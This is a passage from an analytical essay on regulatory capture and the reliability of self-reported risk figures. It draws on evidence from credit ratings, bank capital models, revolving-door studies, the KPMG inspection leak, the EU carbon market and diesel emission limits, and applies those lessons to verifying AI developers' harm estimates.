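The model fits best where a verifier finds something concrete. If a tester gets an AI model to write a working cyberattack, the tester can hide the result but would struggle to invent it. An estimate of expected harm is much easier to distort, because a verifier can slightly change an input, such as the success rate in the earlier cyber example, without hiding any evidence. This also makes large rewards dangerous. A verifier who earned $20 million for finding excess harm would be tempted to inflate the estimate, and Polinsky and Shavell show that rewards for reporting violations encourage officers to frame the innocent.

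The assumption that the firm knows its own type is only partly right. A developer has usage logs and internal test results that nobody else has, but it may not know how much harm its model does once millions of people use it, and it might prefer not to find out. The assumption rules out deliberate ignorance as a tactic, but that tactic could matter a lot in practice, because a verifier can't get an estimate of harm from a firm that never made one.

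Laffont and Tirole also assume that the government wants to serve the public, which they admit is an oversimplification because legislators face lobbyists too. If a legislature sided with the developers, the model's condition for honest reports would still apply, but the legislature would not want to pay to meet it.

### Jobs instead of bribes

A firm has other ways to reward an agency. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendship, keeping quiet about the agency's failings, and campaign money for the politicians who oversee it. Jobs are especially useful because they are usually legal and can be worth more than any plausible bribe.

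They also solve a problem that the three-level model assumes doesn't exist. An official who hides a report in return for a promised bribe can't sue if the firm doesn't pay. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, ask when the official can believe such a promise. In their model, one firm repeatedly brings new products to an agency, which assigns a different expert to each. The government approves the product unless the expert reports evidence of danger. The expert can sometimes hide that evidence, but doing so leaves the expert somewhat worse off.

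A firm can win over experts by giving good jobs to those who clear its products. Hiring is public, so later experts can see that the firm rewards leniency, and the firm has reason to protect its reputation for doing so. A promise of a secret bribe doesn't work, because later experts can't see whether the firm kept it. The firm therefore loses nothing by breaking it, and experts expect it to do so. With hiring, the two sides never need to discuss the arrangement, so investigators may find no incriminating email. The firm can also say that it hired the expert for their skills, which may well be true.

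A firm's promise to pay an expert a salary premium is credible only if the firm cares enough about future approvals. In an illustration by De Chiara and Schwarz, half of the products are dangerous, experts can hide the evidence a fifth of the time, an approval is worth 20 to the firm, and hiding evidence costs the expert 0.5. With these numbers, capture becomes possible once the firm values the next period at about 23% of the present one. If it values the next period at 90%, it can credibly promise a premium of about 2.8, more than five times the expert's cost.

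Conditions in frontier AI seem to favour this kind of capture. Developers release models often, so a verifier would deal with the same few companies repeatedly, and people in a small field notice who gets hired where. But a company that expects to run out of money within two years has less reason to protect its reputation. De Chiara and Schwarz review mixed evidence from other industries, where some regulators seem to favour future employers while others seem to work harder to impress them.

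Banning verifiers from industry jobs would end this form of capture, but industry would lose the useful knowledge that former regulators bring. Some regulators also accept a low public salary because they expect a better one later. De Chiara and Schwarz therefore propose a conditional ban, under which experts may join the industry only if they reported evidence against the firm. If half the products are dangerous, about half the experts could still move. US procurement law already has a temporary rule of this type for officials who award large contracts.

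The conditional ban would be awkward for AI. Many evaluations are neither clearly favourable nor clearly unfavourable, and a verifier who wanted a job in industry would have a reason to exaggerate faults. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that a firm might spend less on safety, because it can hire only the experts who find fault with its products. If the government closes the revolving door without policing bribes, the firm may go back to bribery.

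Capture can't happen in this model if the government refuses approval without evidence of safety, because an expert's silence is then no use to the firm. Laffont and Tirole find something similar when the government can do without a high-cost firm, because a low-cost firm then gains nothing by posing as one. A harm quota could use the same rule by keeping a model off the market until its developer proves that the model fits within the allowance. Developers would then want a favourable report instead of silence. Such a report would be hard to buy if the verifier had to supply proof that others could check, and much easier if an estimate were enough.

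### Burying the regulator in paper

Firms can influence even officials who want no favours. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can come to dominate US rulemaking by supplying too much information. The law requires an agency to consider everything submitted about a proposed rule, and the agency may lose in court if it overlooks something. Companies with lawyers and technical staff therefore have a strong incentive to submit as much as they can. Appeal courts limit the length and font size of briefs, but there is no comparable limit on comments to a regulator.

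Everyone else has to read all this, and public-interest groups run short of the money and experts to do it. They struggle to raise more because few donors are interested in funding work on technical annexes. As these groups drop out, the agency hears mostly from industry, which also makes most of the threats to sue. Even staff who believe in the agency's mission may be relieved when industry offers to draft the rule.

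This would affect the quota setter more than the verifier. A company could submit hundreds of pages on each choice in defining a unit of harm. Wagner draws mainly on pollution rules and explains how the process works, but she doesn't measure how often it decides the outcome. She also thinks it can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate the agency. Those cases wouldn't be capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition, even though the resulting rule would be the same.

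With AI, long technical submissions take very little work to write. AI also makes them easier for agencies and consumer groups to read, so companies may not gain an advantage. But an agency can't learn from a summary which of 40 disputed assumptions is wrong, so it still needs people who understand the subject and have time to argue.

### Seeing things the industry's way

Regulators may also come to share the industry's view without noticing. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that people more readily accept ideas from those who belong to their own group, have high status, or move in the same social circles. Experiments give this some support. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people the researchers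 had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz.

US bank regulation before 2008 had all the conditions for capture. Regulators and bankers often had the same education and moved between the same jobs, and no agency had consumer protection as its main task. After Congress created one in 2010, members of its start-up team visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he thought was on the team. The person, who worked for the existing bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

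Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that such influence decided a policy. Regulators who loosened the rules for banks could point to respectable economic arguments, and perhaps would have found them convincing anyway. Laboratory games with small sums of money don't settle whether the influence changed their decisions. In harm accounting, though, a second, independent measurement would at least expose figures that were consistently too low, even if the verifier sincerely believed them.

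The direction of this influence is harder to predict in AI. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to join because they want to protect the environment. People who choose to measure AI harm may have similar motives. But developers also employ people who worry about AI, often with the same training, and a verifier may see them as colleagues working on the same problem. The developers' staff probably have higher status than the verifiers, because they build the systems that everyone else is trying to understand.

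### Accepting the firm's own measurements

The simplest way for a firm to win over its verifier is to do the verifier's work. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator who can pay for an accurate study or accept a less accurate one from the firm for free. The government can see that a report has arrived but can't judge how good it is, so it pays the regulator the same for either. The regulator passes on the firm's study and keeps the money it would have spent. The firm gains because the government knows less about it, and the firm and the regulator don't have to promise each other anything.

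Suppose that half of all AI models exceed their quota, and that a government pays a verifier $5 million to run a test that is right 90% of the time. The developer offers the verifier the results of its own test, which is right 60% of the time. If the verifier reports those results instead of running the better test, it saves $5 million, and the government can't tell from the report which test it used. A model that passes the developer's test has a 40% chance of being over its quota, compared with 10% for a model that passes the better test.

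A test this noisy would wrongly flag 40% of compliant AI models, so a developer within its quota wouldn't like it. Developers who expect to exceed their quota have the most to gain from it. A test that missed harm but rarely raised a false alarm would suit everyone in the industry, so a biased test is probably a bigger danger than the merely inaccurate one in the model.

In one example from Agrell and Gautier, the US workplace-safety agency limited exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, in 1974. It relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion, but the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. The agency issued the rule anyway, but an agency that accepts an estimate about four times too high may well hesitate over the next rule. It also had little capacity to check such estimates. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of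 workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100.

A regulator's late start can have the same effect as a lack of staff. European electricity-grid operators began drafting common technical rules in July 2009, 20 months before the agency meant to oversee the work was due to open. Sweden's energy regulator adopted the industry's scheme for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament later demanded an independent scheme, the regulator's proposal still drew on the structure and payment amounts of the industry's version. AI developers have a similar head start because they have already written their own risk thresholds and built many of the tests that a new harm-accounting body would need.

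An AI verifier would also depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, which the developer could withhold if the verifier insisted on running its own tests. Even without that threat, the government would have to pay for accuracy and be able to recognise it. Agrell and Gautier point out that the government may decide this is too expensive and settle for the firm's numbers.

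## What happens in finance when the measured firm supplies or pays for the measurement?

Finance is a good place to look for the behaviour these models predict. Borrowers eventually repay a loan or default on it, so researchers can compare the outcome with the reported risk. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and large banks calculate the risk figures that regulators use to set the banks' capital requirements. Many people who rate bonds or examine banks later work for the firms they judged.

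### Who pays for the rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to default, and AAA is the safest grade. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, a firm chooses and pays the agency that rates it.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The average increase was a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds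 that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

Some of the increase in S&P's ratings may have been deserved. Issuers who pay an agency may also tell it more, and the agencies that switched to charging issuers became better at predicting default, relative to agencies that still charged investors. But better information doesn't obviously explain why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest.

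Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model how the payment could distort the rating. Half of all investments in their model are good and never default, while a bad one defaults with probability p. An agency studies an investment in private and judges it correctly with probability e. It shows the issuer the rating it proposes, and the issuer pays the fee, φ, only if it decides to publish. No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency earns nothing by giving one. But if the agency calls an investment good when it privately thinks otherwise, and the investment defaults, investors realise what happened and stop trusting the agency. That costs it future profits of ρ. The agency inflates the rating when

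φ > e × p × ρ

Here e × p is the chance that an investment defaults if the agency thinks it is bad. If the agency judges correctly 90% of the time, 20% of bad investments default, and lost trust would cost the agency $10 million, the expected cost of an inflated rating is $1.8 million, and a $1 million fee isn't worth the risk. In a boom, when perhaps only 10% of bad investments default, the expected cost falls to $900,000 and the agency inflates the rating. This resembles Laffont and Tirole's condition for honest reports, except that the payment is an ordinary, legal fee.

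Honest agencies don't fully solve the problem, because issuers can shop around. Suppose each agency mistakes 10% of bad investments for good ones, and the agencies make their mistakes independently. The issuer of a bad investment then has a 10% chance of getting a good rating from one agency, a 19% chance of getting at least one from two agencies, and a 27% chance with three. The issuer publishes the good rating and investors never see the others. Bolton and colleagues therefore find that two honest agencies serve the market worse than one honest agency, though still better than a single agency that inflates. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) argues that shopping inflates ratings most when assets are complex. Estimates of AI harm are at least as complex, and a developer that could choose among several verifiers would have many different estimates to pick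 from.

### Structured debt before 2008

The best-known failure involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on it in slices. Holders of the AAA slice get their money first and take losses last. A rating agency uses a model to work out how large that slice can be. The bankers who put CDOs together want it to be large because AAA debt sells at the best price. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the model's result before they asked for a rating.

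*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one major rating agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the AAA share that the agency's model allowed with the share that the agency approved. The agency approved a larger share than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth of CDOs by that measure, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the agency made almost no adjustment.

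Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons analysts might have had to overrule a crude model, including the experience of the CDO's manager and any insurance against losses. These didn't explain the adjustments. The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, so the analysts' judgement seems to have made the ratings worse.

The agency had also relaxed its definition of AAA. Of the AAA slices issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met the agency's own default-rate standard for AAA, and over 90% met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA slices would have earned an average rating of BBB, three broad grades lower. They put the difference in value across the sample at about $86 billion.

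The looser default standard distorted the unit of measurement for everybody, whereas each adjustment affected only one CDO. Customers would also have found the looser standard harder to notice because the label stayed the same.

### Why reputation didn't prevent it

Rating agencies had often argued that they could not risk losing investors' trust. In Bolton and colleagues' model, that risk keeps an agency honest only if future business is valuable enough. In a two-period version, the agency stays honest in the first period only if it values the second period's profits at more than 1/(e × p) times the first period's. With the numbers used above, that threshold is about 5.6 times in ordinary years and 11 times in a boom. Near the end of a boom, when everyone expects less business next year, an agency has very little reason to protect its reputation.

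Investors also couldn't easily switch to other rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognised rating agencies, and legislators and other regulators wrote it into their own rules. The category began with seven firms, and mergers reduced it to three. Some investors could buy only bonds with high ratings from a recognised agency, so they needed the rating whether or not they believed it. Courts also protected the agencies by treating ratings as free speech.

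The issuers had more power over the agencies than investors did. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers brought 80% of the business. An agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of income at once, while the damage from an inaccurate rating might take years to appear. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, agencies erred most toward optimism on whichever type of debt earned them the most. In 2005, structured finance brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as corporate bonds.

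Competition also pushed ratings up. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, agencies raised CDO ratings above their own models' results when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It looks as if each agency was matching the other to keep the business. If issuers had merely been picking the most favorable of several honest ratings, slices with two AAA ratings should have defaulted less often.

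Changing who pays wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, points out that S&P's subprime ratings stayed inflated between 2007 and 2009, when issuer pay no longer gave S&P a reason to inflate them. Investors who pay for ratings can also be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward the client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

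Bolton and colleagues would make issuers pay before seeing the rating and make agencies publish every rating they produce. An agency that has already been paid has no reason to inflate a rating, but it also has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues think somebody would have to oversee its methods. AI developers that pay their own auditors raise similar questions, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, tested some of the answers on pollution auditors.

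The ratings research documents biased measurement and a strong financial motive, which together fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Although the agencies were private companies, regulators had built ratings into their rules, so an inflated rating loosened the rules in practice. The agency's ratings also fell well short of its own published standard for AAA, which is a reasonably clear benchmark. The evidence that issuers acted deliberately is much weaker. The SEC went through more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang say the signs of misconduct were mostly a few embarrassing messages. In the most famous one, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". That message is damning about the agency's standards, but it doesn't show that an issuer set out to lower them.

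### Banks that measure their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The older international rules sorted loans into broad categories and required the same percentage of capital for every loan in a category, even if one borrower was riskier than another. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models, and a bank needed less capital when its estimate was lower.

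A bank that builds its own regulatory model is the closest thing in finance to an AI developer estimating its own harm. The regulated firm has the best information and gains when the estimate is low. Supervisors had to approve each model, but many banks ran more than 100, with thousands of parameters in total.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to see what banks did with this freedom. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. Banks estimated default risk for both groups, but only the estimates under the new rules affected capital requirements. Because many companies borrowed from more than one bank, Behn and colleagues could compare two estimates of the same company's chance of default within a year, one for a loan under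 each set of rules.

Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined required capital. For a typical borrower, with a default risk of 0.38%, that gap is only about 0.1 percentage points, but it lowers required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. If banks had used actual default rates, capital requirements across all the loans under the new rules would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. The pattern appeared every year until the data ended in 2012, so the financial crisis can't explain it.

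Banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, even though they reported lower risk to the regulator. An innocent forecasting error would have misled the banks' own loan officers too. The underreporting was also greatest where banks gained most from it: at banks that were short of capital, at banks that mostly made loans, and for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. It was greater still under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

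However, banks don't seem to have lowered their existing estimates, which didn't change much when they moved borrowers to the new rules. The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Perhaps banks lent more to customers whose risk the models underestimated, or stopped recording bad news that the models didn't require.

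The reform also favoured big banks, because only they could afford the models. Those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed under the old rules. Buchanan and Tullock expected incumbents to gain a similar advantage from a pollution limit, although here the advantage came from the cost of compliance.

American banks behaved similarly. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The gap was wider when the loan was large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. In an earlier version, Plosser and Santos put the largest differences at one percentage point of default risk for a whole portfolio, which could make a typical bank's main capital ratio look as much as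 33% better.

Banks also use models to measure trading risk. Each bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed only rarely, so an outsider can count how often it does. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that a bank's losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often in the quarter after its capital fell. In their first draft, these breaches were three times as frequent after a one-standard-deviation fall in capital. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was in danger, which is when a regulator most needs the true figure.

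### What this implies for a developer's own estimates

If an AI developer understated its harm by 29%, the top of the German range, it could cause 140 units of harm and report 99, just inside a quota of 100. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentage, but AI developers would probably find it easier to underreport than banks did. The German researchers could compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults and with a second bank's estimates for the same borrower. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the harm that each AI model causes, and developers don't normally estimate the harm from each other's models. Errors about rare catastrophes would be even harder to detect, because a developer could underestimate the probability of one by a factor of ten for decades before anyone could prove it from outcomes.

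The bank evidence also strengthens the case for crude stand-ins such as compute or electric power. The old banking rules discouraged loans to safe companies by setting flat charges, but banks couldn't change those charges by adjusting a parameter. Behn and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that coarse rules can do better than sophisticated ones when enforcement is weak. Basel III later kept banks' own models with some corrections, so regulators evidently still saw some value in the models.

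On Carpenter and Moss's test, the bank models come closer to capture than the credit ratings do. The explicit public interest is that capital should rise with risk. The estimates moved away from that in the direction banks wanted, and the interest rates suggest that banks knew the estimates were too low. But the supervisors don't seem to have begun favoring the banks over the public. They wrote a rule that relied on the banks, and the banks took advantage of it. I would call that gaming if the banks influenced only the models, and would want evidence that they worked to obtain or keep the rule before calling it capture.

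In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large banks to raise their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that banks did so partly by reducing the deductions that the rules require from capital, without a matching increase in shareholders' money or fall in risk. The size of this effect varied a lot between countries, which suggests that some national regulators allowed their own banks to do this. That would be capture if the regulators were responding to pressure from the banks, but they may instead have acted because their governments wanted to protect the national economy.

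### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Regulators who hope for a job in industry might go easy on future employers, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, or try to impress them by being tough. Most of the financial evidence suggests they are tough, with one important exception.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, followed the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them moved to banks when enforcement was intense. If banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, fewer should move at those times, as the New York Fed (2015) explains. Lucca and colleagues think that regulators acquire skills that banks want. Their data can't rule out individual favours, since a few lenient officials could still get good jobs without changing the overall pattern.

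Lawyers at the SEC show a similar pattern. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) asked whether these lawyers enforce the law less aggressively to win over private law firms that might hire them. They traced 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results fit lawyers who enforce the law aggressively to show off their expertise, although they also found some signs of favour-seeking. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the research covered only cases that reached litigation, and that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before that stage. The study would therefore miss an official who did a firm a favour by never bringing the case.

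Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that in the quarter after a financial firm hired a former regulator, its measured risk fell and it did more to manage risk. They found little evidence of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years on either side of the hire. They could count only public enforcement, so their data would not show investigations prevented by a private conversation. More recent work by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between government and industry take more enforcement actions than those who don't.

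Credit analysts make a better comparison for AI verifiers, because they judge particular products from particular firms. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied moves by Moody's analysts to investment banks. Her data, as ProMarket describes them, cover 245 analysts and 24,406 ratings from 2000 to 2009, and 67 of the analysts went to one of the 20 major investment banks. Accurate analysts were more likely to get such a job, and optimistic ones generally weren't. But optimism did help an analyst get a job at a bank whose deals the analyst had recently rated.

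*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* reports the same kind of favour more directly. It compares the ratings of analysts who were about to change jobs with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. The departing analysts inflated their ratings of future employers but not of other firms they covered. An analyst can therefore be accurate in general and still favour one firm, which a study that averages all of the analyst's ratings could easily miss.

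This exception matters more for AI than the reassuring averages do, because testers of frontier models would repeatedly judge the same few developers that might later hire them. A bank examiner, by contrast, has many possible employers and has never inspected most of them.

Moody's promotion decisions may also have discouraged analysts from reporting bad news. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's tended to promote accurate analysts but was less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. A verifier facing similar incentives could learn to avoid unwelcome findings even if they had no plans to leave.

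Research on staff movement mostly fails to find the shift toward industry that capture theory requires. The inflated ratings for future employers are a real bias with an obvious motive, but nobody has shown that the employers asked for them, though De Chiara and Schwarz would say they didn't need to.

### The same bank under two examiners

US law allows an unusually clean test of whether regulators apply the same rules equally strictly. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months, and the banks can't choose whose turn it is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the grades that the two examiners gave the same bank. The sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

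Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the federal downgrades. Banks also reported worse loans when a federal examiner was in charge. This matters for harm accounting because it suggests that the figures a firm supplies depend partly on who will check them. Banks with more lenient state examiners were more likely to get into severe trouble later, so the state examiners were probably judging banks less well than the federal examiners.

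Agarwal and colleagues found the same leniency in the 2012 and 2013 versions of their paper but explained it differently. In 2012, they wrote that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences. By 2013, they had concluded that state examiners cared more about the local economy and had different staff and budgets, and they found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job in banking. A state examiner who goes easy on a local bank to protect local jobs, or for lack of resources, may be making a mistake, but this is not capture unless the bank caused the preference or the shortage.

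### A leak from the inspectors

The clearest evidence of intent comes from auditing. Companies pay accounting firms to audit their accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of those audits. These inspections are a back-check, a second, independent measurement that tests the first. They work only if auditors don't know which audits the board will pick.

Staff at the board leaked confidential information about upcoming inspections to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, where they wanted jobs. KPMG then altered its records of past audits to avoid bad results, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). JD Supra recounts that KPMG staff used the leaks between 2015 and 2017 to review their work for seven banking clients. KPMG's head of audit learned of the leaks in March 2016 and at first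 did nothing. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay a $50 million penalty (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). Its former head of audit paid $100,000 in 2022, which the PCAOB (2022) called its largest settled fine for an individual.

In this case, unlike the others, investigators had records proving that people on both sides knew what they were doing. The leaks also fit De Chiara and Schwarz's idea that the hope of a job can work better than a bribe. They corrupted some inspections at one firm, but they don't show that the board as a whole shifted its policy toward auditors. The authorities also discovered and punished the scheme, which counts against capture of the whole system.

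KPMG needed only to know which audits the inspectors would review. It didn't have to change their standards or persuade them to ignore a bad audit. A developer that learned which models, safeguards or test questions a verifier planned to sample could likewise fix those and leave the rest alone. The verifier's findings about the sample would then be accurate but would mislead readers about everything it hadn't checked.

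## Do regulated industries win loose quotas?

The German banks and KPMG distorted how others measured them. A company doesn't need to do that if its limit is loose enough. The EU's carbon market, diesel exhaust limits and fishing quotas are useful tests of whether industries win loose limits, because the carbon cap can be compared with actual emissions, the diesel limits with a number in a law, and the fishing quotas with published scientific advice.

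### More carbon permits than carbon

The EU Emissions Trading System opened in 2005 with a three-year trial. Power stations and factories had to hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and they could trade permits. Each government set its own limit on the number of permits in a national plan and gave most of them to plants for free. The European Commission could demand a lower limit.

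Governments knew their countries' total emissions but had no good records for the roughly 10,000 plants in the scheme. According to *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006), they asked the industries for the figures in 2004, and the industries mostly supplied them voluntarily and in a hurry. Companies knew that their permits would depend on the answers, so they had a reason to choose the higher figure when in doubt. But officials checked the figures against other records where they could, and companies did not want competitors to exaggerate. Governments then used the figures as a baseline to project emissions for 2005 to 2007.

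In 2005 EU governments handed out 2,088 million carbon permits, and the plants emitted 2,007 million tonnes. Traders hadn't expected a surplus. On Monday 24 April 2006 a permit cost €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their permits allowed. Other announcements followed, and by Friday the price was €13.35. The number of permits had been public for almost a year, so the price fell because traders learned how little the plants had emitted. Companies couldn't carry permits from the trial phase into the next one, and by the end of 2007 a permit cost a few cents.

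A surplus of permits may be due to over-allocation, which means that firms received more permits than they would have used without any limit. It may also exist because firms cut their emissions in order to sell spare permits. Ellerman and Buchner tried to separate the two explanations.

Ellerman and Buchner first divided each country's net surplus by the total surplus of the plants that had permits to spare. The ratio is well below 1 in a country where some plants are short and others have extra. German plants with a surplus had 46 million spare permits and the rest were 25 million short, which gives a net surplus of 21 million and a ratio of 0.45. In Lithuania only three plants out of 100 were short, the ratio was almost exactly 1, and the country used about half its permits. It is hard to believe that nearly every Lithuanian plant found a way to cut emissions in the first year. Countries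 with ratios above 0.6 received 29% of all permits and had a surplus of about 100 million, which Ellerman and Buchner treat as a rough upper estimate of over-allocation. They admit that no theory determines where to set the cutoff.

To estimate the real cuts, Ellerman and Buchner needed to know what the plants would have emitted without the scheme. The companies' own baseline put emissions at 2,078 million tonnes around 2002. Economic growth, less the usual improvement in efficiency, would have raised that by 3.5% to about 2,150 million in 2005. Actual emissions were 144 million tonnes lower, a cut of nearly 7%. But if companies had inflated the baseline, the real cut was smaller, and if the true baseline was 6.4% lower, there was no cut at all. Ellerman and Buchner thought a bias that large was unlikely and concluded that the scheme had probably cut emissions by between 50 and 200 million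 tonnes. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used a different statistical method and also found both over-allocation and real cuts.

So an error of about 6% in figures that came from industry could decide whether the scheme had achieved a good deal or nothing.

The winners were mainly manufacturers. Steel, paper and ceramics plants each received over 15% more permits than they used, while power stations as a group received slightly fewer than they used. Ellerman and Buchner say governments arguably meant to be generous to manufacturers. Power companies still did well, because they could charge customers for the market value of permits they had received free. The surplus would have been about twice as large if the Commission hadn't cut 290 million permits from the three-year national plans.

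Later reforms took the power to set the limit away from national governments. The Commission cut the national plans for the second phase harder, and in 2013 a single EU cap replaced them. Most power companies now had to buy their permits at auction. These changes didn't end the surplus. It had reached about two billion permits by 2013, largely because the 2008 recession reduced emissions and companies could use cheap credits from abroad. Since 2019 a reserve has automatically withdrawn some of the excess. The EU also sped up the yearly reduction in the cap, from 1.74% of a fixed amount to 4.3% in 2024.

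The cap is now much tighter. Analysts at S&P Global expected permits to average €68 in the second quarter of 2026. Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026) reports that emissions in the sectors covered fell 1.3% in 2025 and have halved since 2005. The target is a 62% cut by 2030. The cap isn't the only cause of falling emissions. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes a 5.5% fall in emissions from German industry in 2025 largely to the weak economy.

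### A limit multiplied by 2.1

For diesel cars, the EU legislature set the limit itself. A 2007 law limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, to 80 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 6 standard. Cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted far more on the road, in some cases because their software recognised the test. The EU therefore added road tests. But the Commission's rules for those tests, which a committee of member states approved, let cars emit 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, for a transitional period and 1.5 times the limit after that.

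The Commission's stated reason was statistical and technical uncertainty in the new tests. A car that emits exactly 80 milligrams will sometimes measure higher by chance, so some margin is fair. But a manufacturer that knows the margin can design a car to emit 160. Measurement error also doesn't easily explain why the factor would fall on a fixed date, unless the Commission expected the instruments to improve by then. DW reported that the purpose was to give carmakers time to adapt, and BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* says the concession followed industry lobbying. The Greens in the European Parliament tried to block the concession in 2016 but, according to Greens/EFA's *Ruling stops license to pollute*, did not get the majority they needed.

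Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had restricted traffic to clean up their air, sued because the new limits were looser than Euro 6. They won in 2018, as the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) explains. The court held that the cities could sue because it read EU law as stopping them from keeping out cars that had passed the new tests. It also held that the Euro 6 limit was an essential part of the 2007 law, so the Commission had no power to change it. Even if technical problems justified some adjustment, the court found, a gap this wide made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. It left the looser limits in force temporarily so that the EU could write new rules.

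Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, threw out the cities' case. It held that the rules for approving cars didn't limit the cities' power to restrict traffic to reduce pollution. The rules therefore didn't directly concern the cities in the legal sense, so the cities had no standing to sue. The court never decided whether the Commission had been allowed to multiply the limit.

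An AI harm quota could easily have the same problem. A developer would almost certainly have the right to challenge its quota in court as too strict, but a city, a hospital or a bank might not have the right to challenge it as too loose.

### Three days in December

National fisheries ministers set most EU fishing quotas behind closed doors, although the scientific advice is public. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises how much of each stock boats can sustainably catch. The European Commission then proposes limits, and the ministers settle them in about three days of negotiation each year.

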